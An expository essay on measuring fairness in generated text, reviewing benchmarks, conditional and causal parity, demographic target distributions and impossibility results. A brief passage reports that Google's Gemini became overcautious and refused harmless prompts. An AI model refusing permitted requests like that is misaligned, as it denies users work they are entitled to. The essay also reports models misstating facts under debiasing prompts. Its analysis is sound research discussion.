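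Suppose a 25-year-old asks whether it is safe to start isotretinoin, a drug for severe acne. The drug can cause severe birth defects, so a good answer to a woman warns her not to become pregnant while taking it. This warning is of little use to a man. If a scorer returns 1 when the answer contains the warning and 0 otherwise, a model that answers both patients correctly has a Wasserstein-1 distance of 1, the worst possible value. The model could reduce the distance to 0 by warning nobody, which is dangerous, or by warning everybody, which is clumsy but not dangerous. Accuracy parity avoids this problem because it compares error rates, but someone must decide which answers are errors.

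Cases where text should differ by group may be a minority even in medicine. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* drew 1,144 prompt pairs from a collection of health conversations, and a model labeled 87 of them as pairs where race or gender changed the right answer.

The prompts "Libya is" and "Iceland is" are harder to judge. Huang and colleagues treated the difference in sentiment between the continuations as bias, and their training roughly halved it. But Libya has been through two civil wars since 2011, while Iceland is one of the most peaceful countries. A model that learned from news articles would write gloomier sentences about Libya even if it added no prejudice. To equalize the sentiment, it could describe Libya as cheerfully as Iceland, invent troubles for Iceland, or say little about either country. The models seem to have done the last of these to some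 extent. With the strongest sentiment penalty, the share of continuations that mention the country fell from 23.0 to 12.8 percent for the model trained on news, and from 31.1 to 2.1 percent for the one trained on Wikipedia.

The facts about a country don't justify every gap, though. The same set of templates includes "People from ___ are" and "My friend from ___ told me that", and a civil war in Libya doesn't justify calling Libyans dishonest. An average over all the templates mixes gaps that reflect events with gaps that reflect prejudice, and nobody can separate the two using the average alone.

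### Questions that require a difference

To "discriminate" can mean to tell groups apart or to treat them unjustly. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, argue that fairness research on language models often confuses the two. Of the 40 components in the 37 benchmarks they reviewed, 32 reward a model for treating groups the same. One reason is convenience, since a program can swap one group word for another and check whether the output changes, regardless of context.

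They distinguish three kinds of test:

- Descriptive questions ask about the world as it is, such as which groups are overrepresented in an occupation.
- Normative questions ask how it should be, such as who should get a loan, so the answer key depends on a value that people can dispute.
- Correlation tests leave open which of these the output should reflect. "The woman worked as" is an example.

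The prompt "Libya is" belongs to the last kind, which is why its result is hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues consider correlation tests too vague to show whether a difference is desirable, so they built four descriptive and four normative benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Kind | Example of what a question asks |
|---|---|---|
| Religion | Descriptive | Which of two countries had a higher share of Christians |
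| Occupation | Descriptive | Which group is overrepresented among social service assistants |
| Law | Descriptive | To which group a synagogue may restrict its search for a director |
| Asylum | Descriptive | Whether Catholics or Protestants from Mexico have the better case |
| Assumptions | Normative | Whether it is more harmful to assume that a man in a wheelchair, or another man, failed to follow a discussion |
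| Offensive phrases | Normative | Whether a joke about poverty is more harmful about Africans or Europeans |
| Affirmative action | Normative | Whether to make a greater effort to recruit Black or white management analysts |
| Cultural appropriation | Normative | Whether a Lakota or a white person should avoid wearing a war bonnet |

Each benchmark has 1,000 questions where the right answer picks out one group and 1,000 where it treats both the same. Let $A$ be the number of questions of the first type, out of $N$, for which the model picks the right group. Let $F$ be the number of questions of the second type for which it wrongly picks a group. The two scores are

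$$\text{DiffAware} = \frac{A}{N}, \qquad \text{CtxtAware} = \frac{A}{A+F}$$

Difference awareness (DiffAware) measures how often the model correctly distinguishes between groups when it should. Contextual awareness (CtxtAware) falls when the model also distinguishes between them where it shouldn't. Random guessing gets one third on both. The scores need to be read together, because a model can do well on one and badly on the other. A very cautious model that picks the right group in a tenth of the cases that have one, and never picks a group wrongly, gets 0.1 on DiffAware and 1 on CtxtAware. A model that always picks a group, and picks the right one whenever there is one, gets 1 on DiffAware and 0.5 on CtxtAware.

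Wang and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B. GPT-4o and Gemma 2 9B had almost perfect scores on two popular fairness benchmarks, between 0.95 and 1, but rarely scored above 0.75 on the new measures. Models that did better on a general knowledge exam had higher contextual awareness but not higher difference awareness. All ten models are now obsolete, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. The results still show that a model can do very well on tests that reward equal treatment and miss differences that matter.

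The benchmarks use multiple-choice questions, so they don't show whether a model would write an appropriate letter or medical answer. They also leave out medical differences. The 1,000 legal questions of each type come from only 66 scenarios, each reworded about 15 times, and reflect US law at the end of 2024. A wrong answer to a descriptive question may only reflect missing factual knowledge, so *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) excludes the descriptive benchmarks.

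People can agree on what a model answered on the normative benchmarks and still disagree on whether it was right. The affirmative action questions assume that employers should correct for past discrimination, so someone who rejects that view would see a low score as a good sign. Wang and colleagues accept this and recommend that users choose the benchmarks whose values they share. They generally advise against averaging across the benchmarks.

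### What happens when models try to be less biased

An easy way to try to reduce bias is to ask for unbiased answers in the prompt. Wang and colleagues tested four such instructions on three of the larger models, including "Please ensure your answer is unbiased and does not rely on stereotypes." Difference awareness fell in nearly every case, most of all on the normative questions. Factual answers also got worse. For example, a model that had correctly said that women were overrepresented in an occupation would say, once given the instruction, that neither women nor men were. The exception was the asylum questions, where Wang and colleagues suspect that the instruction made models more willing to say that one of the groups had a valid claim.

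Some of this happens because the model is following instructions to ignore the group. One of the instructions tells it that using protected characteristics would be illegal and asks it to imagine a question with those characteristics removed. The factual errors are more worrying, because a request to avoid stereotypes doesn't justify misreporting labor statistics.

Instructions in the other direction, which encouraged models to recognize differences, did no better. The three prompts of this kind raised difference awareness on the normative questions but had little effect on the descriptive ones. Contextual awareness generally fell because the models also began to differentiate between groups they should have treated alike. A general instruction seems to change how often a model differentiates between groups without making it more accurate about when to do so.

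Wang and colleagues could compare the base and instruction-trained versions of five models, and the trained versions did better on both measures. They can't say which part of the training helped. Base models are also often poor at answering multiple-choice questions in the requested format, which could explain some of the gain.

Training a model to recognize differences between groups can lead it to give harmful explanations for correct answers. *DART* (2026) gives the example of a question about whether a Catholic diocese may favor Catholics when hiring a director of religious education. The original model wrongly said no, on the ground that employers should consider qualifications and not identity. After training on examples of correct reasoning, it correctly said yes, but explained that Catholics "possess superior moral understanding". The paper calls this "harm drift". A benchmark that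 checks only the yes or no would record an improvement. People who prefer a model to ignore groups by default can cite this example, because the original answer was wrong about the law but did not insult anyone.

### Conditional demographic parity

One way to keep a parity criterion is to compare only cases that are alike in the respects that should count. Let $L$ stand for these legitimate factors. Conditional demographic parity requires

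$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=a, L=l) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=b, L=l)$$

for every pair of groups and every value $l$. The strong version requires the same distribution of scores for both groups at each value of $L$. One of the reward constraints that Choi and colleagues tested has this form.

In the isotretinoin example, the legitimate factor is whether the patient could become pregnant, and the word "woman" is only a rough substitute for that. If each prompt describes a patient who is male or has had a hysterectomy, neither answer needs the warning, and parity between the two answers is again the right standard. A chatbot could apply the same idea by asking whether the patient could become pregnant.

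A counterfactual prompt pair conditions on everything the two prompts have in common, so researchers can condition on a legitimate factor by writing it into both prompts, as the manager did with the facts about the store. This doesn't work for Libya and Iceland, because researchers can't write a prompt that gives Iceland the same recent history as Libya. They can only narrow the topic, for instance to the two countries' coastlines.

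The choice of $L$ can also cause a test to miss bias that it should detect. Suppose a company uses a model to write references from personnel files, and the model recommends people for management mainly if they have led a project.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Share who led a project | 60% | 30% |
| Recommended, if they led a project | 80% | 80% |
| Recommended, if they didn't | 20% | 20% |
| Recommended overall | 56% | 38% |

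Conditional parity holds exactly, although the demographic disparity is 0.18. Whether this disparity is acceptable depends on how supervisors assigned the projects. If they chose men over equally able women, conditioning on projects means treating the supervisors' bias as a legitimate difference. Conditioning on more factors makes it easier to excuse bias in this way. With enough factors, no two employees are alike, so there are no matching men and women to compare.

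Refusing to condition has a drawback too. If the model must recommend women and men at the same rate while treating those with the same record alike, its letters would have to ignore who had led a project, which an employer reasonably wants to know. The lender in Dwork and colleagues' example had the same problem when it could no longer use the credit score.

### Removing only some causal paths

Under a causal criterion, whether a difference between groups is fair depends on how it came about. *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* (Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko, 2026) applies this idea to text in which the model must invent several facts about a person. In its main example, an analyst needs invented profiles to test an employment service and prompts the model for a story about a 40-year-old person "recorded as female", including her education, employment status and salary.

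The causal diagram for this request has arrows from sex to education, employment and salary. Education also affects employment and salary, and employment affects salary. Age is a background factor, which may be associated with sex without being an effect of it. A salary gap between men and women can then have three parts:

- The direct effect runs from sex to salary without passing through education or employment.
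- The indirect effect passes through one or both of them.
- The spurious effect comes from background factors, for instance if the men in the population are older.

Leave out employment for a moment and suppose that salary in thousands of dollars is $20 + 5M + 4E + 0.2\,G$, where $M$ is 1 for men and 0 for women, $E$ is years of college and $G$ is age. On average, men have 3 years of college and women 2, as an effect of sex, and the men are 45 years old and the women 40. The gap is then

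$$\underbrace{5}_{\text{direct}} + \underbrace{4 \times 1}_{\text{indirect}} + \underbrace{0.2 \times 5}_{\text{spurious}} = 10$$

Equal average salaries would require removing all \$10,000. Conditional parity given education and age would remove the direct \$5,000 and leave the rest. The causal approach lets the analyst keep or remove each part separately, for example by keeping only the \$4,000 that comes from education.

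Earlier work on path-specific fairness made such choices for a single prediction. A language model can fill in a whole profile, in which education is both an output and a cause of later outputs. The method of Okanović and colleagues, CFG, handles this in five steps:

1. A language model reads the request and lists which facts the user supplied and which ones the story needs.
2. CFG estimates how these facts go together in a reference population, using survey data.
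3. It takes a causal diagram from a library or has a language model propose one.
4. The user chooses which effects to remove. CFG then changes the survey data accordingly, working through the attributes in causal order and keeping each person's rank among comparable people. This resembles quantile matching, but follows the diagram.
5. CFG draws a complete record from the changed data, and the language model writes a story that contains those values.

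The user can also exempt some paths as a "business necessity", a term from disparate impact law. If education is exempt, CFG keeps every path from sex to salary that goes through education, including the one that then goes through employment, but removes the path that goes through employment alone. Separating the paths is safest when the exemption also covers any attribute that sex affects and that in turn affects education. Otherwise the method needs stronger assumptions.

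If the user removes all effects of sex on the generated attributes $y$, then for a supplied sex $x$ and background factors $z$,

$$P_{\text{CFG}}(y \mid x, z) = P_{\text{survey}}(y \mid x_0, z)$$

where $x_0$ is a baseline group. The right side doesn't depend on $x$, so this is conditional demographic parity for the whole profile, given the background factors. It also works in reverse. If the user supplies a finished profile and asks for the person's sex, the education and salary give no clue, and CFG draws the answer from the mix of men and women of that age.

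The choice of baseline group matters because full removal makes that group's outcomes the standard for everyone. In the experiments, the baseline is men or white people, so under full removal women receive profiles from the male distribution.

Okanović and colleagues tested CFG with four language models on three US surveys from 2023 and on a simulated population whose true effects they knew. One of the models, Qwen3.8-27B, also extracted the facts from every story. When CFG removed nothing, its stories reproduced the population's gaps in final outcomes, such as low salaries or diabetes, with an average error of 0.49 to 0.66 percentage points. With ordinary prompting, Llama 3 8B had an error of 4.14 points. Adding the survey's probabilities to Llama's prompt raised its error to 12.42 points, but doing the same for a small Qwen model cut its error from 10.25 to 1.74.

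The next table shows the average gap between groups before and after removal, in percentage points. Intermediate outcomes are ones that can affect later outcomes, such as income in the drug use survey.

| Outcome | Effects removed | Population | CFG stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate outcomes | All | 8.65 | 0.64 |
| Final outcomes | All | 6.56 | 0.54 |
| Simulated salary | All except paths through education | 9.27 | 4.15 |

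These are good results for the sampling method, but they show less about language models than they seem to. CFG chooses the facts and the model only writes them down, which it did correctly in at least 98.7 percent of cases, so four different models gave nearly the same results. The "before" figures describe the surveyed population, not the stories the models would have written by themselves.

CFG also controls only the attributes in its table. A story could give a woman the same salary as a man but describe her as lucky to earn it. Okanović and colleagues acknowledge that their stories may still contain stereotypes. No suitable survey exists for a reference letter about a real employee or a sentence about Libya. Even with a suitable survey, the method needs a credible diagram and must keep or remove all the background factors together.

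Exempting education raises the same question as conditioning on it. If schools held girls back, part of the remaining salary gap results from that unfairness. With the diagram, the analyst at least has to state which path is acceptable, so others can object to that choice.

### Who decides which differences are warranted?

So far, whoever builds the system or the test has usually decided when text about different groups should differ. With CFG, the user selects the paths. Wang and colleagues wrote their own answer keys, and one of them, who has legal training, collected the legal cases by hand. Huang and colleagues left the question open and suggested that law or regulators might define the desired behavior.

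*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* has the most explicit procedure for deciding when text should differ. Its labeling policy treats the group as irrelevant to positively framed requests by default. To label a difference as warranted, the labeling model must name the specific content that should change. This is a sensible requirement because stereotypes are easily mistaken for relevant facts. The researchers withheld their scoring rubrics to avoid presenting these judgments as the truth.

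Wang and colleagues suggest following the philosopher John Rawls's principle that social and economic inequalities should benefit the least advantaged the most. This may help with affirmative action, but it doesn't determine how negative a sentence about Libya should be.

Ordinary users disagree about when text should differ. In *"One-Size-Fits-All"?*, Lucy, Blodgett and colleagues (2023) varied the names, roles, locations, dialect and writing style in inputs to text generation systems and studied how people expected the systems to respond. People who wanted the text to adapt cited social norms, cultural differences, the relevance of the information that had changed, and a wish to accommodate the user. Those who wanted it to stay the same thought adaptation was unnecessary, too difficult for a system to do well, or likely to rest on false assumptions, and some believed there is one correct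 way to write. Both sets of reasons are sound, but they apply to different requests.

There is little evidence on how far people agree about particular cases. Huang and colleagues' annotators reached an agreement beyond chance of 0.47, where 1 is perfect, but they were rating only the sentiment of sentences. In the counterfactual invariance experiments, three language models judged how well answers used a person's race or gender when it was relevant. They gave identical scores 72 percent of the time, but their agreement beyond chance was only 0.39. Neither figure shows whether people would agree that a difference was warranted. The closest evidence comes from Jung and colleagues' study of criminal defendants, in which participants' ideas of fairness varied a great deal. A test of generated text could measure this agreement directly by having several people label each prompt pair before anyone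 sees the answers. Where they disagreed, the test could report the gap without calling it bias.

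## What mix of people should a model write about when the prompt names no group?

Zheng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Be Generated?*, asked six language models 30 times each to create a character who is a CEO in the United States. The prompt included no gender, so the models had to supply one. Depending on the model, between 77 and 100 percent of the characters were women.

The 77 percent share of women in the models' output is well above three possible targets: women's share of current US chief executives (33.0 percent), their share of US residents (49.8 percent), and equal shares for both genders (50.0 percent). Anyone who defends the output must therefore argue either for deliberately showing more women or for having no target at all.

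When the prompt names no group, the group appears only in the output. We therefore have no input groups whose rates we could equalize, as we do when testing whether a model describes Emily and Jake alike. We instead need a target distribution, which is the demographic mix that the characters should have across many outputs. No single character's group can be wrong, because a character such as the chief executive is invented.

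### Why the usual criteria don't supply a target

Zheng and colleagues reviewed thirteen fairness criteria and found that none of them selects a target.

- Demographic parity and its conditional version compare decisions about people whose groups are known beforehand.
- Seven criteria, including equalized odds and calibration, need a true outcome, which an invented person doesn't have.
- Fairness through unawareness holds automatically, since the prompt contains no gender, but this tells us nothing about the mix of characters.
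- Individual fairness needs existing people and a measure of their similarity. Counterfactual fairness and a related criterion need a causal model of such people.

We can make demographic parity produce an answer by pretending that the model picks its characters from a pool of real people. Let $P(a)$ be group $a$'s share of the pool and $r_a$ the chance that the model picks any given member of that group. The group's share of the characters is then

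$$q(a) = \frac{r_a P(a)}{\sum_b r_b P(b)}$$

If everyone has the same chance, $q(a) = P(a)$. Parity then requires 49.8 percent women if the pool is US residents and 33.0 percent if it is current chief executives. So even this version of parity depends on someone choosing the pool.

### From a population to a target

Zheng and colleagues argue that anyone who sets a target makes four commitments, and they state their own for each:

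1. **What the target is for.** They assess invented characters in ordinary present-day settings, and each character counts once. What the model distributes is the possibility of appearing in a role, not access to the real job.
2. **Whose representation counts.** The evaluator has to name a population and defend its relevance to this use. They choose the residents of the place in the prompt.
3. **How much each person counts.** They give every resident equal weight, because nobody has defended a reason for unequal weights.
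4. **Which numbers to use.** They take each group's share from censuses, surveys and population estimates.

Their argument for using the mix of residents is that the prompt places the character in US society, so it matters which US residents appear. If a model never writes a Muslim engineer in a country where Muslims live, it treats being Muslim as incompatible with being an engineer, and that needs a justification.

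Zheng and colleagues object to using jobholders as the target because the current mix of chief executives results from schooling, hiring, promotion and discrimination, among other things. An evaluator can't use the statistics to separate the acceptable causes from the unacceptable ones. Adopting the 33.0 percent figure therefore means choosing to reproduce their combined result, and the figure's accuracy doesn't justify that choice. Zheng and colleagues would accept a jobholder target for a workforce simulation or a historical reconstruction, where the declared purpose is to reproduce the real mix.

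Under the resulting target, a model should make the character a woman 49.8 percent of the time in every role, whether chief executive, nurse or cleaner.

### If people don't count equally

The main alternative gives each category equal weight. This makes little difference for gender but a great deal for religion. The study's source for Egypt lists seven religious categories, and Muslims make up 95.2 percent of the population. Under equal weighting, only one Egyptian character in seven would be Muslim. Each Christian would count about 20 times as much as each Muslim, because Christians are 4.8 percent of the population but would get the same total share.

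The result of giving each category equal weight also depends on how the categories are defined. With the same seven categories, Christians in the United States would get 14 percent of the characters. Splitting them into Catholics and other Christians would raise their total to 25 percent, even though the population is the same. If each person has equal weight instead, the total stays at 64 percent no matter how Christians are divided.

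One can also reject equal weight in order to correct for past exclusion. For a group with population share $P(a)$ and weight $\omega_a$, the corrected share is

$$\frac{\omega_a P(a)}{\sum_b \omega_b P(b)}$$

Raising a group from 10 to 30 percent of the characters requires giving it a weight of about 3.9 if everyone else has a weight of 1. Zheng and colleagues don't oppose such corrections, but they point out that a general wish for more visibility doesn't determine the weight. Someone has to say which groups get more weight, how much more, and why. Being small isn't enough to justify more weight, because a group's size doesn't determine whether it is disadvantaged.

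If someone rejects equal weight without defending an alternative, the procedure produces no target. We could still report that a model writes only about women, but we couldn't say how far that is from the right share.

### If residents aren't the right public

Counting each person equally doesn't by itself favor residents over jobholders. If the relevant public is current chief executives and each counts equally, the target is 33.0 percent. The argument therefore depends on the geographic reading, which Zheng and colleagues assume, though they acknowledge that the wording of the prompt doesn't require it. In other uses, the relevant public could be a country's citizens, the intended readers, speakers of a language or the system's users. More than one may be relevant at once, and the framework has no general rule for combining them.

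Those who favor resident statistics object that jobholder statistics reflect past injustice. This objection also applies in part to resident statistics, because injustice has shaped borders and migration too. They reply that living in a country doesn't depend on getting the job in question. That is a real difference, but it supports using resident statistics only if one already thinks that how people get the job shouldn't affect who appears in stories.

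The same rule is harder to defend for age, which the study doesn't include. About a fifth of US residents are under 18, so the rule would make about a fifth of fictional chief executives children. Counting only people who could hold the job would fix this, but a critic may then ask why work experience shouldn't count too, and counting only experienced managers would bring back much of the labor market's inequality. Zheng and colleagues say that a target based on qualified or eligible people would need a separate defense. Their rule is more plausible for gender, race, religion and sexual orientation, because none of these prevents anyone from running a company.

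I think the resident target is a defensible choice for open-ended fiction despite these objections, but its defenders haven't shown that it is the only one.

### How far six models are from the resident target

To apply their target, Zheng and colleagues built AP-Bench, a set of 51,840 texts by six models. The prompts cover 12 places and six roles: doctor, nurse, engineer, teacher, CEO and cleaner. Half ask for a story and half for a character description. In each format, half the prompts leave demographics open, and the other half require the model to state the character's gender, race or ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation without specifying any of them.

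They measured the difference between a model's mix $q$ and the target $P$ with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It compares both distributions with their midpoint $m = (q+P)/2$:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(q,P) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_a q(a)\log_2\frac{q(a)}{m(a)} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_a P(a)\log_2\frac{P(a)}{m(a)}$$

The result is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. A model that writes every US chief executive as a woman scores 0.31 compared with US residents and 0.46 compared with current chief executives.

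The table averages the results for race or ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation, using the prompts that required these details. The last column shows how much the score for a single combination of place, role, format and attribute changed, on average, when equal shares for each category replaced the categories' shares among residents.

| Model | Divergence from resident shares | Divergence from equal categories | Average change per combination |
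|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Max | 0.606 | 0.536 | 0.333 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.599 | 0.558 | 0.330 |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.561 | 0.493 | 0.355 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.556 | 0.487 | 0.311 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.554 | 0.486 | 0.333 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.508 | 0.462 | 0.279 |

These gaps are far too large to be due to chance, since a model that matched the resident target exactly would be very unlikely to score above 0.033. Matching that target would require changing the group of 64 to 72 percent of the characters, on average.

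Replacing the target changed the models' averages by only 0.04 to 0.07, because increases for some combinations canceled decreases for others. The changes for individual combinations were much larger. With a pass mark of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3, between 12.8 and 40.0 percent of the weighted combinations switched between passing and failing. Only Claude and Qwen traded places in the ranking of the models.

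A separate comparison used US stories whose prompts left gender open. Replacing resident shares with jobholder shares raised the average gender divergence by only 0.030 to 0.061, but the average size of the change for a single role was 0.139 to 0.166, because divergence rose for some roles and fell for others. For example, if every nurse and engineer in the stories is a woman, the switch to jobholder shares lowers the divergence for nurses and raises it for engineers.

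The largest gaps were for sexual orientation. In the six places with suitable data, 94 to 98 percent of people are straight, yet Claude Sonnet 5 had a divergence of 0.933. A value that high is possible only if at most about 7 percent of its characters were straight on average.

That result doesn't describe what the model writes by default. When the prompt didn't ask for these details, a typical set of 30 texts contained no usable statement of race, religion or sexual orientation. Requiring a model to state a character's orientation may make it more likely to choose a less common one. In a follow-up experiment, asking for one attribute at a time also produced different mixes from asking for all four.

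Only gender appeared often enough to measure under the open prompts, with divergences from 0.116 for Gemini to 0.291 for GPT. GPT's divergence is close to the 0.31 that a model would get if it always picked the same gender for a given role and place. The gender mix can also depend on the language of the prompt. In a preliminary test with DeepSeek V4 Flash, women made up 68.4 percent of the characters in English but 43.2 percent in Chinese.

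Zheng and colleagues don't treat these scores as proof that a model is fair or unfair. That would require the further premises that distance from a fully justified target measures unfairness and that their score is close enough to that distance. Generating more texts reduces sampling error, but it can't fix poor population data or show that residents are the right population to use as the target.

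### Women in text, men in images

Part of models' tendency to write about women seems to come from the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) had the open model OLMo 3 write 9,600 stories about workers in 15 occupations, from prompts that didn't state the workers' gender. They tested the base model and the version produced by each of three further training stages.

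Compared with the base model, the odds of a female character were 2.31 times as high after the first stage, 2.77 times after the second and 3.14 times after the third. If half of the base model's characters were female, the shares after the three stages would be 70, 73 and 76 percent. The base model received a differently worded prompt, which may explain part of the first increase, but the three later versions all received the same wording.

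Women were more common in the stories than in US labor statistics, except in heavily male occupations. Training raised the share of women but did not remove the base model's occupational stereotypes. The data for the first stage of training contained only 7.7 percent more female words than male ones, which Gadhia and colleagues consider too little to explain the increase.

Image models can lean the other way, toward men. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) compared four versions of Stable Diffusion with US labor statistics for 20 occupations. On average, the share of women in the images was 20 to 31 percentage points below their share of the workforce. Women make up 48 percent of scientists in the statistics but 1 to 18 percent in the images. For chief executives, an instruction to show more women would move these image models closer to any of the three targets but move the text models further away.

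### Equal shares, real shares or the user's choice

Many evaluations use equal shares without defending them. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a widely used benchmark known as HELM, counts the words that refer to each group in a model's output. With $K$ groups, its measure of demographic representation is

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_a \left|q(a) - \frac{1}{K}\right|$$

where $q(a)$ is group $a$'s share of those words. In HELM's own example, five male words and two female words give a score of 0.214. HELM allows other reference distributions, but the uniform one is the default.

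Because HELM counts words, its result can differ from a count of the people in the stories. If one story calls a man "he" ten times and three stories each call a woman "she" twice, women are three of the four people but account for only 6 of the 16 pronouns.

A uniform target is particularly odd for summaries. If a news article contains eight references to men and two to women, a summary with four references to men and one to women keeps the same mix, yet its HELM score is 0.3. *Bias in News Summarization* (2023) therefore uses the mix in the source documents as the reference, which gives this summary a score of 0. Uniform targets are still used elsewhere, for example in *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (2025), which applies one to the contents of text data sets.

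The choice of target can reverse a conclusion about bias. Shrestha and Srinivasan (2025), in *LLM Bias Detection and Mitigation through the Lens of Desired Distributions*, compared models' gender associations for 225 occupations with an even split and with US labor statistics. The Llama and Qwen models they tested showed no bias when measured against the even split, but notable bias when measured against the statistics. For example, 92 percent of dental assistants are women, so a model that treats them as equally likely to be men or women is biased by the second standard. The method scores short template sentences, so it doesn't show whom these models would write about in a story.

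Another approach is to let users choose. Nizam and Davis (2026), in *Who Defines Fairness?*, built a system for image models that lets a user ask for equal shares, real-world shares or a custom mix. If the target for a group is 20 percent of 50 images, the system sends 10 prompts that name that group. A language model looks up the real-world shares and reports its sources and confidence. If it finds no reliable figures, the system uses equal shares of six skin types, unless the user sets a different default.

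With the equal target, the share of dark-skinned people in images of high-status jobs rose from under 2 percent to 30 percent, close to the target of a third. Nizam and Davis say they don't determine which target is correct. A user could set a target that excludes a group entirely.

Their own defaults involve a moral choice. They use labor statistics for doctors where available, but reject arrest statistics for "a person suspected of a crime" because those partly reflect how police operate. Zheng and colleagues make much the same objection to labor statistics, which partly reflect how employers hire. Someone who accepts one source and rejects the other needs to explain why.

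### Gemini's historical images

In February 2024, Google's Gemini image generator added diversity without regard to context. It produced Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and apparently refused to create images of white people (Gizmodo, 2024). Critics, including Elon Musk, called the company "woke", and Google suspended the feature (Morris, *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*, 2024).

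Raghavan (2024), a Google senior vice president, explained the failure in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, since a user who asks for football players probably doesn't want them all to have the same ethnicity. But the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become too cautious and refused some harmless prompts. Anthis and colleagues point out that outsiders lacked information about how Gemini generated these images, which made the failure harder to assess.

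A prompt can restrict the mix without naming a group. "A German soldier in 1943" doesn't mention race, but the date and the army make some depictions historically misleading. "A person walking a dog" leaves the choice open. The first prompt calls for what Zheng and colleagues term historical reconstruction and the second for ordinary present-day fiction, so the same target can't suit both. When a prompt explicitly specifies race, as in Raghavan's example of a Black teacher in a classroom, there is no racial mix to choose.

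The problem wasn't unique to Gemini. *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) tested two methods that add diversity instructions to prompts about historical events. On average, they made the depicted demographics 11.03 percent less accurate and increased the divergence from the real level of diversity by 181.66 percent. The paper proposes giving the image model relevant historical facts along with the prompt. This helps when there is a record of who took part, but for an invented present-day chief executive, the 33.0 and 49.8 percent figures are both accurate, and adding more facts won't settle which one to use.

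## Can parity be guaranteed for a general-purpose model?

A general-purpose model can't satisfy demographic parity for every population at once unless it treats everyone the same. It can satisfy parity for one use and one stated population, and a test can show how close it comes. People disagree about how useful such limited guarantees are.

In the 2025 version of *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs*, Anthis and colleagues argue that fairness, as the technical criteria define it, is "intractable" for general-purpose language models, a term that covers both logical impossibility and practical difficulty. They acknowledge that they didn't develop their claims mathematically and that new criteria might avoid the problems. Their claims that parity can fail when the population changes and when developers combine systems rest on other researchers' theorems. The other steps in their argument are about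 practice.

### One rule, many populations

Suppose a bank approves everyone who earns over \$40,000. In one town, 60 percent of each group earn more than that, so the bank satisfies parity. In another town, 70 percent of one group and 40 percent of the other do, so the same rule produces a disparity of 0.30.

Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021), in *Impossibility results for fair representations*, prove that every yes-or-no rule violates demographic parity in some population, unless it gives everyone the same answer. If the rule isn't constant, one person gets a yes and another gets a no. If they belong to the same group, anyone in the other group gets a different answer from one of them. Either way, two people from different groups get different answers. In a population where everyone in the first group is like one of these people and everyone in the second is like the other, one group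 always gets a yes and the other always gets a no, so the disparity is 1.

The argument also applies to a language model, whose output is random. Let $f(x)$ be the probability that a scorer counts the response to prompt $x$ as positive. If $f$ varies at all, there are two prompts that name different groups and have different values of $f$. A population made up of these two prompts has a disparity equal to the difference between those values.

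This kind of failure needn't involve bias. A model might write cheerfully about weddings and sadly about funerals, whether the prompt names a woman or a man. If all the prompts about women concern weddings and all those about men funerals, the disparity in sentiment is 1, but the difference comes entirely from the topics.

Counterfactual prompt pairs avoid this problem because both groups get the same mix of topics. A model whose output doesn't depend on the group word satisfies parity for every mix of pairs, so the theorem doesn't rule out a guarantee of this kind. But such a model also loses useful differences between its responses to the two groups, such as the pregnancy warning for isotretinoin.

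The theorem also covers populations far more extreme than most that a bank or chatbot will encounter. If 5 percent of each group's prompts change, each group's rate moves by at most 0.05, so the disparity grows by at most 0.10. Changes in the groups' relative sizes don't affect the disparity, because each rate is an average within one group. Lechner and colleagues note that parity is achievable when the designer knows the population in advance.

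### Combining components that satisfy parity

Many AI products pass the output of one model to another. Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, showed that such a system can violate a fairness criterion even if each component satisfies it. In one of their examples, everyone in one group has a 0.75 chance of a positive decision. In the other group, half have a 0.5 chance and half are certain to get one, so the average is also 0.75.

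Suppose these are loan applicants who apply to two lenders, each of which decides independently with these probabilities.

| | Group $a$ | Group $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of approval | 0.75 for everyone | 0.5 for half, 1 for half |
| Approved by a given lender | 75% | 75% |
| Approved by at least one | 93.75% | 87.5% |
| Approved by both | 56.25% | 62.5% |

The rates in the third row are

$$1 - 0.25^2 = 0.9375 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0.5^2) + \tfrac{1}{2} \cdot 1 = 0.875$$

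A second application helps only people the first lender refused. In group $b$, these people all come from the half with a 0.5 chance of approval, while those refused in group $a$ still have a 0.75 chance. If a borrower needs both approvals, for example because each lender covers half the loan, the gap is the same size but favors group $b$.

Requiring the same distribution of approval probabilities in both groups would fix this example, but only because both lenders give each applicant the same probability. When the two components differ, even strong demographic parity isn't enough. Suppose a company uses one model to screen résumés and another to screen cover letters, and interviews only applicants who score 1 on both. Each model gives half of the men and half of the women a score of 1 and everyone else a score of 0. The two models pass the same men, but each passes exactly the women the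 other rejects. Both models satisfy strong demographic parity, yet the company interviews half of the men and no women.

Components can also interfere with each other by competing. Suppose an employer bids to show a job ad to half of the women and half of the men on a website. A seller of household goods independently bids for 60 percent of the women and 20 percent of the men, and wins whenever both bid. The job ad then reaches 20 percent of women and 40 percent of men. Dwork and Ilvento discuss this situation, though not with these numbers. They also note that the employer can equalize the rates by bidding for more women, but if the seller mainly targets new mothers, those mothers still don't see the job ad.

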